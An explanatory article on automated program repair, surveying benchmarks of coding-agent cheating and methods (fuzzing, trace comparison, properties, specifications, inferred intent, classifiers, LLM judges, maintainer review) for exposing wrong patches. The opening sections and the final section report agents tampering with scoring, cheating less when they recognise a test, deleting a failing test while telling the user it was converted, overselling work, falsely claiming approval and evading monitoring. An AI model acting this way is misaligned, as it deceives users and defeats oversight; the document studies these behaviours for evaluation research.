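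### How often current models cheat

Measured rates of reward hacking vary enormously between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. It counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

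| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's report of the same results. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, so capable agents can have low rates.

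These rates are for ordinary computer tasks, and bug fixing is only one kind of work such agents do. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. A repair benchmark wouldn't measure this kind of false success.

Gray Swan's cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are equal, but the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in nearly all of that benchmark's environments and substantial in only two.

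In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the results suggest that a model that rarely cheats in a recognisable test may cheat more often in ordinary use.

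Detection is uncertain too. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some cases as cheating, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions looked honest, but on closer inspection the numbers it described differed from those in its code. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits that a program can detect. This gives dependable counts for the planted exploits, but a model may also find others.

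Studying real coding sessions avoids the problem of recognisable tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% each, though the two groups may overlap. In one session, an agent that had to update a project's integration tests deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then told the user that it had converted the tests.

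## Can stronger tests and specifications expose wrong patches?

Monitoring can catch a model that cheats, but exposing an unintentional mistake requires a test that the patch fails. The main obstacle is that each new test needs an expected result, which is known as the oracle problem. Repair researchers have taken expected results from rules that hold for every program, the old version of the program, properties that people write, a language model's guess at the programmer's intent, and the developers' own fix.

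### Rules for every program

No program should crash or misuse memory. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues built a filter called Opad on this rule in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (2017). A fuzzer mutates the inputs of the existing tests, sometimes producing tens of thousands of new ones for a single bug. Opad runs the buggy and patched programs on each input and checks for crashes. It also runs Valgrind, which detects memory errors and leaks, on both the old tests and the new inputs.

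Opad doesn't reject a patch for every crash, because large programs have other bugs, and a correct patch for one bug leaves the others in place. It counts only the cases that got worse:

O = |{*t* : the buggy program passes *t* and the patched program fails *t*}|

Opad rejects the patch if O is above zero. If O had also counted failures that the two versions share, Opad would have rejected correct patches for 53% of the bugs.

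Yang and colleagues tested Opad on 45 bugs from the GenProg collection, using 427 overfitting patches.

| Repair system | Overfitting patches | Rejected by Opad |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg and AE | 120 | 49 |
| Kali | 17 | 7 |
| SPR | 290 | 265 |
| All | 427 | 321 (75%) |

The 75% depends heavily on one bug in the image library libtiff. Opad rejected all 248 patches for that bug and 73 of the 179 patches (41%) for the other 44 bugs.

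Opad also rejected the correct patch for that libtiff bug. The buggy program had always stopped before it reached an outdated assertion. The correct patch let the program continue to the assertion, which failed, and Opad counted this as a new crash. The assertion was a real bug, which libtiff's developers fixed once they heard about it, but the patch didn't introduce it. Opad rejected two correct PHP patches as well.

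These losses matter when Opad guides a search. SPR normally finds correct patches for 11 of the bugs. For another libtiff bug, the correct patch changes a condition from "more than 1" to "more than 2", but SPR's search first reaches 13 patches that effectively disable the branch. The branch handles malformed images, and the fuzzer produced malformed images that crashed all 13 patched programs. With the crash check alone, SPR then reached the correct patch, bringing its total to 12. Adding the memory checks reduced the total to 10, because SPR lost the two PHP patches.

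Opad can't detect a wrong answer if the program neither crashes nor accesses memory it shouldn't, so it misses the patch that makes `larger(5, 3)` return 3. The generated inputs can also fail to trigger the bug. Yang and colleagues looked for generated inputs on which the buggy program and the correctly patched one behaved differently internally, even if neither crashed. They found such inputs for only nine of the 45 bugs. For the other 36, knowing the correct output for every generated input would not have helped.

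The approach is even weaker in languages that manage memory for the programmer. Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to Java by treating any new runtime exception as a crash. The adapted version caught none of 110 wrong patches at first, and only three when they gave it more inputs.

### The old program as a guide

A buggy program produces correct output for most inputs. Xiong and colleagues use this to judge patches without needing expected outputs. They assume that a correct patch barely changes how the program runs on tests that already passed but clearly changes how it runs on tests that failed.

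To compare two runs, they record the sequence of statements that each one executes. The distance between sequences *a* and *b* is

distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |LCS(*a*, *b*)| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences is the longest sequence you can get from both by deleting items. If a test executes statements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the patch and 1, 2, 6, 5 after it, the LCS is 1, 2, 5 and the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

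The method then works as follows:

1. A random test generator called Randoop runs on the buggy program for three minutes. The method keeps up to 20 of the generated tests that run a method the patch changes.
2. It labels each generated test by finding the original test whose run is closest to it. If that one passed, the generated test counts as passing, and if it failed, as failing. The method discards ties.
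3. It runs every test, old and new, before and after the patch, and measures the distance between the two runs.
4. It rejects the patch if the largest distance on any passing test is at least 0.25, or is at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests.

The patch described earlier made a chart-drawing method return at its first line. Step 4 catches this patch because the statements that drew the chart no longer run.

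The generated tests target patches that happen not to change the program's behavior on the existing passing tests. In one example, a text-replacement function crashed when a list contained a missing value. The repair tool Nopol made the function skip its main loop whenever the parameter `repeat` was false. `repeat` was true in every existing test that passed and false in every one that failed, so the patch seemed to change only the broken cases. Given a new input with `repeat` set to false and no missing values, the old program would run normally, while the patched one would skip the loop.

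Xiong and colleagues tried the method on 139 patches for Java bugs, of which 29 were correct. It rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches and none of the correct ones, which raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%. With only the existing tests and no generated ones, it still rejected 54.

The filter rejected none of the 29 correct patches, but that result probably overstates its accuracy, since all 29 came from older repair tools, which make small changes. When Xiong and colleagues tried it on 194 patches written by human developers, it rejected 16 (8%). In ten of those cases the program behaved almost as before but executed different statements, for example by calling another method that does the same job. Language models can also restructure code as they fix it, so 8% may be a better estimate of how many correct patches the filter would reject today.

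Its misses had more ordinary causes. In 21 of 48 cases, only one failing test ran the changed method, so there was no original passing test to compare with. In 27 cases, including some of those 21, Randoop didn't produce useful tests. Xiong and colleagues also had to leave out two of the benchmark's six projects because Randoop couldn't generate any tests for them.

The method relies on a guess about which behaviour the patch should preserve. Poracle instead lets the user state the condition under which the old behaviour must stay the same. For `larger`, which always returned its first number, a user could state that nothing should change when *a* ≥ *b*. The buggy program gives the right answers on those inputs. It returns 5 for (5, 3), so a patch that returns 3 is wrong.

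The old program can't be used to check a patch on the remaining inputs, where *a* < *b*. Suppose a patch keeps the old output whenever *a* ≥ *b*, and otherwise returns 2 if *a* is 1 and 5 if it isn't. This patch passes both original tests and preserves everything the user listed, but it wrongly returns 2 for (1, 4). A preservation condition can therefore catch regression introduction but not incomplete fixing.

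### Properties and specifications

A person can also state a property that every correct output must have. Haskell programmers often do this with QuickCheck, which tests the property on 100 random inputs by default. For `larger`, one such property is that the result is never smaller than either number. About half of all random pairs have the bigger number first, so 100 pairs would almost certainly expose `return b`.

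*PropR* (Gissurarson, Applis and colleagues, 2022) used such properties to guide repair. Its example is a function that should count the items in a list. The function correctly replaces every item with 1 but then multiplies the ones instead of adding them, so it returns 1 for any non-empty list. The programmer has written a unit test checking that "abc" has length 3, and a property stating that joining a list to itself doubles its length.

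PropR removes a suspicious expression, here the multiplication, and uses the Haskell compiler to list everything available that has the right type to fill the gap. It tries each suggestion, and only `sum` and `length` pass both checks. Both are correct repairs. Either check alone would have been weak, since a function that always returns 3 passes the unit test and one that always returns 0 satisfies the property.

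Gissurarson and colleagues ran PropR on 30 student programs for a calculator that reads, simplifies and differentiates formulas. Each program failed at least one of 20 unit tests and at least one of 23 properties. PropR found patches for 13 of the programs. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 70 patches by hand for overfitting. They found it in 19 of the 23 patches generated with unit tests alone (83%, though the paper gives 85%), 21 of the 33 generated with properties alone (64%), and nine of the 14 generated with both (64%).

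A few programs could account for this apparent improvement, because the sample is small and the patches aren't independent. Some programs received only overfitting patches and others only good ones. Gissurarson and colleagues estimate that just three or four of the 30 programs got a correct repair.

Patches overfitted to properties in new ways. One patch simplified any product containing a variable to zero. This satisfies the property that multiplying by zero gives zero, but it should violate others, such as associativity. In a few runs, the random formulas all happened to equal zero, so the patch passed. Some accepted patches were empty, because the original program had failed a property on one set of random formulas and passed it on the next. A permanent test using the input that first exposed the bug would prevent this.

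A formal specification goes further than a handful of properties because it is meant to define the correct result completely. In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) wrote specifications for the six first-year programming exercises that Smith and colleagues had used to study overfitting. They checked patches with Pex, a tool that searches a program's possible paths for an input that violates the specification. They ran any such input on the original patch to confirm the failure.

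They also checked whether more tests would have been enough. For most exercises, the extra tests covered every input within small bounds. For the median of three numbers, for example, one set used all 125 combinations of integers from −2 to 2. In each pair of figures below, the first is the number of student programs for which a tool found a patch that passed its tests, and the second is the number for which a patch also satisfied the specification. The tools worked on different versions of the exercises, so the rows aren't comparable.

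| Tool | Original tests | About 100 or more added | About 1,000 or more added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol | 32 patched, 6 correct | 8 patched, 6 correct | 8 patched, 6 correct |
| Angelix | 89 patched, 23 correct | 36 patched, 33 correct | 20 patched, 16 correct |
| GenProg | 127 patched, 30 correct | 256 patched, 10 correct | 193 patched, 11 correct |

Zemín and colleagues conclude that extra tests remove wrong patches without producing more correct ones. That fits Nopol, which repairs conditions with a solver, but it understates the benefit for Angelix. With the smaller set of added tests, the number of programs Angelix repaired correctly rose by ten, and the number with only wrong patches fell from 66 to three. The larger set undid much of this gain because Angelix hit the two-hour limit on 69 programs, up from five with the original tests.

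GenProg's results are strange, because stricter tests shouldn't double the number of programs with a patch. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of GenProg's search. That seems a weak explanation for such a big change, and a fault in the test set-up might explain it better.

They compared specifications with held-out tests, which many earlier studies used to grade patches. They collected 2,120 distinct Angelix patches from the archive of an earlier study and ran the instructor's tests on them. Of the 422 that passed, only 80 satisfied the specification, so the other 342 (81%) were wrong. One exercise, finding the smallest of four numbers, accounted for 272 of the wrong patches. For the median exercise, 49% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

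So held-out tests can miss a lot even in programs of about 30 lines. But anyone can write a complete specification for these programs, and Zemín and colleagues don't recommend the method for industry, where specifications are scarce and expensive. The weak specifications in the Dafny collections suggest that people also often get specifications wrong.

### Guessing what the programmer meant

A language model can try to infer a specification when nobody has written one. Many repair systems have a model write tests from the text of an issue, but the patch and the tests can then be based on the same misreading of the issue.

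*Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this by making a model produce several conflicting readings of the program's intent. Its system, AdverIntent-Agent, gives GPT-4o the buggy code and the failing tests, but no issue report, and asks it to describe what the code is supposed to do. It then tells the model to suppose that this description is wrong and propose another, until it has three.

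Next, the model writes tests for each reading, using the same inputs but different expected outputs. If fewer than a third of the outputs differ from those of the first reading, the system discards the new reading as too similar and asks for a replacement. Finally, it writes patches for each reading and runs them on the developers' tests and the new ones.

In one example, a faulty function counts certain vowels in a word. Positions in the word are numbered from 0. In the developers' only failing test, the input is "aBCdEf" and the expected output is 1.

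| Reading | "aBCdEf" | "Apple" | "AeioOU" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all capital vowels | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Count capital vowels at even positions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Count all vowels at even positions | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The developers' test rules out the last reading, but not the other two. Those two give different answers for the input "AeioOU", 3 and 2, and anyone who knows what the function is for can say which is right. The correct reading is that the function counts capital vowels at even positions, which wasn't the model's first guess.

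Ye and colleagues examined the readings for 300 Java bugs. The first reading matched the intended behaviour in 62% of cases, and at least one of the three matched it in 81.7%. Both figures depend on GPT-4o, which derived the intended behaviour from the developers' fixes and judged whether the readings matched it.

The new tests did much less to remove wrong patches. They led the system to discard overfitting patches for 12 of the 835 bugs in one benchmark and seven of the 164 in another. On the larger benchmark, without being told where the faults were, the system still had passing patches for 135 bugs but correct ones for only 77. This isn't very surprising, because tests based on the wrong reading will accept a patch based on the same reading, and the system can't find out on its own which reading is right.

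It may be better used to ask a developer a short question. Choosing among three one-sentence descriptions is probably easier than reviewing three patches, as Ye and colleagues argue, but they didn't test this with developers. Also, in 18.3% of cases, none of the descriptions was correct.

Other results suggest that language models still struggle to write good tests for repairs. Rajan cites a 2026 benchmark, SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

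### Testing against the developers' fix

For a bug that developers have already fixed, their fix can supply the expected outputs, because what it returns on any input is an acceptable answer, though perhaps not the only one. PatchDiff and TestJack both depend on this. So do UTBoost and SWE-ABS, which added tests to SWE-bench that rejected agents' patches the benchmark had previously accepted.

The reference patch is also needed to check the tests themselves. Rajan took eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch and had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to catch those patches. The batch also included three tasks where the supposedly wrong patch later turned out to be the real fix.

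A valid test has to pass on the reference patch. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. The model used a wrong import path in one test and passed the same argument twice in another. A third test required Django's `escape` function, which is meant to encode HTML characters, to decode them.

A useful test must also fail on the wrong patch. Rajan had a language-model judge read each test and predict whether it would do so, then ran the tests to check. One run of the experiment sent every test to the judge, while three others first removed the tests that failed on the reference patch.

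| Tests the judge approved | No filter, one run | With the filter, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch, as they should | 5 | 26 |
| Fail on the reference | 14 | 0 |
| Pass on both patches | 0 | 16 |
| Could not be decided by running them | 5 | 26 |

Without the filter, 14 of the 19 approvals that Rajan could check were mistaken. With it, 16 of 42 were still mistaken, all for tests that the wrong patch also passed and that therefore did not expose it. In the run without the filter, the judge's verdicts implied that the new tests had repaired seven of the eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one of these repairs.

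Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a newer one would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The experiment's main lesson, whatever the model, is that running a test on two patches takes little effort and answers questions the judge could only guess at.

When Rajan later required every new test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch, the approach produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data, and for all nine that Rajan found in a sample from Nvidia's. The tests can also reject patches they weren't written for. Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches on eight DeepSWE tasks and wrote tests to catch them. When run on all 437 passing patches for those tasks, the tests rejected 31, including the original 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so some of them may be acceptable solutions.

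The main risk of this method is that a test that passes on the reference patch can still be too strict. TestJack's fairness check on each test is meant to prevent this, but it reintroduces a model's judgement.

Stronger tests make deliberate cheating harder. Rajan cites an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, in which one agent attacked the graders and another repaired them. The success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. It is less clear how much stronger tests improve a model trained on them. One project that strengthened the tests in three training sets reported gains, but a preregistered experiment on short Python exercises found that leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 percentage points. Those exercises are much simpler than repairing a real project, so the result may not apply there.

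Benchmarks and training sets can use all of this because their bugs already have fixes. A new bug has no reference patch, so there would have been no way to identify Rajan's 65 invalid tests. In a live repair, each of those tests could have made a correct patch look wrong.

The buggy program is a poor check on whether a test is valid. A good reproduction test fails on it, but so does a test with a wrong import path, and a pass/fail record doesn't distinguish the two. An agent that revises its patch to satisfy the broken test may turn a correct repair into a wrong one. To prevent that, someone has to read the error message, and often the issue, and decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

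## Can edit limits, learned judges or human reviewers tell a real fix from a false one?

A deleted check or an unexplained `return` makes a patch look suspicious before anyone runs the program, even without a reference patch or better tests. Researchers have built rules, rankings and learned judges based on such clues, and some companies use these tools to decide which patches a developer sees.

### Forbidden edits

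Nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches only removed functionality, so an obvious safeguard is to forbid such removals. In 2016, Tan and colleagues proposed seven anti-patterns, which are kinds of edit that a search-based repair tool may not make. According to *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), five cover deletions, one covers early exits and one covers conditions that are always true.

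One of the deletion rules prevents a tool from deleting the only statement in a block. Gao and colleagues illustrate it in *Program Repair* (2022) with a block whose only line is `ret = 1;`. Without that line, the program still reaches the block but does nothing there. The early-exit rule targets patches like the one that made a chart-drawing method return at its first line.

A tool can apply most of these rules by matching text, which takes little computation. Tan and colleagues found that the rules made repair at least 1.5 times as fast, because the search no longer tried the forbidden edits. This speedup doesn't measure how many of the remaining patches were correct. The wrong repair `return b` breaks none of the rules, because it deletes no statement and adds no exit or condition. A patch can also disable a branch with a condition that happens never to be true, which is hard to recognise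 from the text.

The rules can also block correct fixes. Developers fixed two of the bugs in the Kali study by deleting an `if` statement, and one bug in the Closure compiler by adding an early `return`. A strict ban on deletions and early exits would reject all three, much as DeepFix's identifier rule would reject the right correction of `totl`.

A tool can rank suspicious patches lower instead of rejecting them. Some tools rank small patches first, on the assumption that a small change is less likely to break behaviour that already works. For `larger`, this puts the wrong patch first, because `return b` is a smaller change than adding the comparison the function needs.

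### Learning from human patches

Prophet learns its ranking from fixes that human developers made in the past. Long and Rinard describe each candidate patch by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as what kind of change it makes and how the nearby code uses the same variables. In outline, the score is

score = *L* × exp(*θ*₁*φ*₁ + *θ*₂*φ*₂ + …)

*L* is higher for statements that are more likely to contain the fault, judging by which tests run them. Each *φ* is 1 if the patch has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each *θ* is a learned weight. Training sets the weights so that the human fix scores well against other possible changes to the same program. The features don't depend on variable names, so the weights can carry over to new projects. Prophet then tests the candidates in order of score.

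Jiang and Xiong (2017) report in *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* that Prophet produced correct patches for 15 of the 105 bugs in the GenProg benchmark (14.3%) and wrong ones for 24 (22.8%). About 38% of the bugs it patched therefore got a correct patch. GenProg patched 18 bugs, two of them correctly, but Prophet also had a richer set of edits. SPR is a fairer comparison because it searches the same patches using hand-written rules. Prophet's learned ranking gave correct patches for four more bugs than SPR in the normal search space.

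Jiang and Xiong also wanted to know how much a skilled person could do with the same weak tests. They picked 50 bugs at random from Defects4J, ten from each of five Java projects. Jiang, then a doctoral student with four years of Java experience, tried to fix them using only the source code and the tests. He didn't know the projects beforehand and spent at most five hours on each bug. When a patch passed the tests, he compared it with the developers' fix.

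He produced an equivalent fix for 42 of the 50 bugs (84%). He found no patch for three, which required specialist knowledge. His patches for the other five passed the tests but were incomplete. For one bug in a charting library, a test showed that a quotation mark had to become `&quot;`, and his patch did only that. The developers' fix also converted other special characters, which he couldn't have known from the tests.

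Only five of his 47 passing patches (11%) were wrong, and none of the five broke anything that had worked before. On 40 of the same bugs, a Java version of GenProg produced two correct patches and six wrong ones. The source code evidently contains a lot of information about the right fix that the tests lack.

A repair tool can use some of this information. ACS draws on code comments and existing source code as well as tests, and it correctly repaired only four of those 40 bugs but produced no wrong patches. The 84% comes from one person's work, so it shows that correct repairs are possible despite weak tests but doesn't predict how well a ranking model could do.

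### Classifiers on realistic patches

A patch classifier predicts whether a passing patch is correct or overfitting. *ComPass* first rewrites code without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and trains a neural network to represent both versions alike. It then trains the network on patches that people have labelled.

*ComPass* reports a precision of 87.5%, a recall of 88.7% and an accuracy of 88.4% on 2,274 patches for Defects4J bugs. Overfitting patches are the positive class, so 87.5% of the patches the classifier rejected were wrong, and it rejected 88.7% of the wrong patches. These figures imply that about half the test patches were correct and that the classifier rejected about 12% of the correct ones.

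Repair tools usually produce many more wrong patches than correct ones. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, assembled 819 patches that ten traditional tools had produced under the same time limit, and only 129 were correct. If *ComPass* had the same error rates on these patches, it would accept about 113 correct ones and 78 wrong ones, so about two fifths of the accepted patches would be wrong.

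Williams and colleagues didn't test *ComPass*, but they ran other detectors on these patches and on 170 from the language model RepairLLaMA.

| Detector | Accepted patches that are correct, traditional tools | Correct patches lost, traditional tools | Accepted patches that are correct, RepairLLaMA | Correct patches lost, RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept every patch) | 16% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
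| LLM4PatchCorrect, a language model | 40% | 55% | 49% | 63% |
| A score for how natural the code looks | 17% | 46% | 38% | 21% |
| Invalidator, which also runs the program | 21% | 8% | 38% | 11% |

LLM4PatchCorrect rejected 87% of the wrong patches from the traditional tools, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. With overfitting as the positive class, its precision would be 89% and its recall 87%, about the same as the headline figures for *ComPass*. When a set has few correct patches, these measures can be high even if many of the correct patches are rejected.

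The naturalness score did badly for a different reason. It accepted about half of the wrong patches from traditional tools but 77% of those from RepairLLaMA, possibly because language models write natural-looking code even when it is wrong.

Williams and colleagues also compared each detector with a developer who reads the patches in random order. They used the 45 bugs for which the traditional tools had found at least one correct patch. On 71% to 96% of these bugs, depending on the detector, the developer had a 95% chance of finding a correct patch after reading no more patches than the detector required.

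This comparison slightly understates how useful the detectors are. It assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch the detector accepted before reaching a correct one. It also leaves out the 47 bugs that had no correct patch, where a detector that rejects everything saves the most time. Neither limitation affects the finding that LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch on 21 of the 45 bugs.

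### Unfamiliar projects and tools

A classifier may learn patterns specific to the projects and repair tools in its training data instead of what makes a patch correct. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2025) tested classifiers on projects they hadn't trained on and found that they generally performed worse. The paper's own classifier was 91.7% accurate on one collection of patches but 77.2% accurate on another.

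Checkers can also do worse on patches from a new repair tool. Wu and colleagues describe a retest of nine checkers on 1,988 patches from a tool called PraPR, only 83 of them correct. The learned classifiers and similarity-based methods did worse than before. Xiong and colleagues' method, which compares program runs, had rejected no correct patches from older tools, but in the retest it rejected three of the ten correct patches it could handle.

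Losing a correct patch does little harm if another correct one is ranked next, so Wu and colleagues also report how the same method performed on ranked lists of patches from ten repair tools. The top patch was correct in 176 cases before filtering and 127 afterwards, counting each tool and bug separately. A newer filter called PRISM raised the number to 185, so filtering can help, but a developer has to test a filter on the patches it will receive.

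Most of this research concerns patches from older tools. *BloomAPR* (2025) points out that few studies of patch assessment have looked at patches from language models, which can be quite different.

### Language models as reviewers

A general-purpose language model can judge patches without being trained on labelled ones. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested three such judges on patches from 35 coding agents for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each judge saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared the verdicts with the benchmark's test results.

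| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Passing patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

If an agent resolves 60% of its issues and GPT-6 Sol judges its patches with the error rates in the table, about 74% of the accepted patches would pass the tests, up from 60% without the filter. But the filter would also discard more than a fifth of the passing patches. The true false-acceptance rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because the benchmark's tests reject some correct patches.

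On the same issues, the judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. This can distort comparisons between versions of an agent. After one change to the set-up and effort level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its test-based success rate fell by 0.4 points, but its success rates as scored by two of the judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

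Many of the judges' errors come from misreading code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 37% of the wrong acceptances happened because the judge overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check that the task had explicitly requested. Judges also rejected correct code because they misunderstood a statement or couldn't see the library functions that the code used.

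Giving a judge written criteria doesn't remove these errors. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge at Google that follows written criteria for each bug. It rejected 219 (43.5%) of 504 patches that had passed a reproduction test, often because they left the root cause in place. But for five of the patches, the judge reported compilation errors even though they had compiled and passed the test. As with Rajan's judge of generated tests, running the code would have shown whether the judge was right.

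A judge that rejects some good patches can still be worth using. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a judge at Meta rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones in a benchmark. Meta accepted this loss because poor patches waste reviewers' time and could make engineers stop trusting the system.

### A judge as the training reward

A judge that reads code can catch problems that a compiler or a weak test suite misses. It is still a proxy oracle, because it measures whether a patch looks right to that judge. Using it as a reward carries the same risk as using a test suite. According to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), each false pass trains the model to produce similar "surface-level" patches.

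A judge is also likely to repeat its mistakes. If it tends to overlook a missing check for empty values, it will probably do so on many tasks and give the fixer a full reward each time. The fixer can learn from these rewards to leave out the check, without understanding the judge.

Li cites research from 2023 in which models trained against a fixed reward model kept scoring higher on it while their true performance eventually fell. Research from 2025 found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to approve a model's wrong answers. Li's own results are consistent with these findings, since better agents produced more convincing failures. But Li compared existing agents and didn't train any against the judges.

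A judge can still be a much better reward than a compiler, as it was in Sun and colleagues' experiment. A separate check would measure the improvement more reliably, as long as it is never used in training.

### Withholding doubtful patches

A repair system can also decline to show a patch. In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues tested this at Google on 174 human-reported bugs. The repair agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded if it passed a test the agent hadn't seen.

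First, a small language model predicts from the bug report alone whether the agent will succeed. It gives higher chances to reports that describe a clear problem, point to the relevant code and suggest a simple fix. If the predicted chance is below 50%, the system skips the bug.

A larger model then checks the patches written for the remaining bugs. It reads the report and the original code, writes a short specification of a good fix, and judges the patch against that specification. The system can accept every patch that the model approves, or only those with the highest confidence scores.

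| Filter | Bugs with a patch to show | Average success rate of the patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% |
| Keep only high-confidence patches | 25 | 35% |
| Keep only the very highest | 12 | 53% |

In the strictest setting, about half of the patches that a developer sees are good, compared with one in nine without filtering. But the system loses many good repairs. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one attempt, and I calculate from the published rates that only 17 of those 47 survived the first stage.

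If the agent produced just one good patch for a bug, the strictest filter, used alone, would let it through only 16% of the time.

The filter also lets some wrong patches through. According to one bug report, numbers should appear without a decimal point in one situation. The agent changed a setting so that the decimal point disappeared everywhere. The model's specification also left out this distinction, so the judge approved the patch.

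For bugs that already have a reproduction test, reading a few more patches may work better than filtering. On 50 bugs found by automatic checkers, half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were acceptable, and the strictest filter raised that share to 62%. A developer who instead read four randomly chosen passing patches had a 74% chance of finding an acceptable one.

The case for withholding patches depends on how much harm a bad one does. In a 2014 study by Tao and colleagues, people repaired real bugs with the help of generated patches. *ComPass* cites the study as evidence that poor patches can make developers perform worse. If so, showing no patch is sometimes better than showing a doubtful one.

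### What maintainers reject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they normally would (METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 patches by five language models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which were which. Most of the models' patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

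The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Two of the three categories, failing to fix the issue and breaking other code, concern what the program does. The third is code quality, which includes wordy code and departures from the project's conventions. A patch rejected for code quality may still be correct, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong.

Reviewers often objected to code quality, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many rejections also came from functional errors. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

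Human developers normally revise their work after a review, but the models had no chance to do so. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

Maintainers can notice problems that no test covers, but their verdicts vary. Wu and colleagues describe another study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). A single reviewer's rejection is therefore weaker evidence against a patch than failure on a valid test.

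### The agent's own account

Zhang's study of real coding sessions, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, shows why it is risky for a busy reviewer to rely on the agent's summary of what it did.

The agent that deleted a failing integration test mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning and said that most of the core functionality remained intact. Its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick, and omitted the deletion.

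The code compiled and passed its style checks, so neither the compiler nor the style checker would have alerted the user to the deletion. The list of changed lines would have shown it, as would a comparison of the tests that ran before and after the change.

Severe cases like this were rare. Zhang used a language-model judge to detect overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The judge flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Only blatant cases or those with serious consequences counted as severe, so milder exaggeration was probably more common. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

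Such summaries don't necessarily mislead a judge that can also see the patch. Li expected the language-model judges to accept more failed patches when they saw the agent's final message, but randomly varied whether they saw it and found no such effect on average. A user who reads only the summary can't compare it with the patch.
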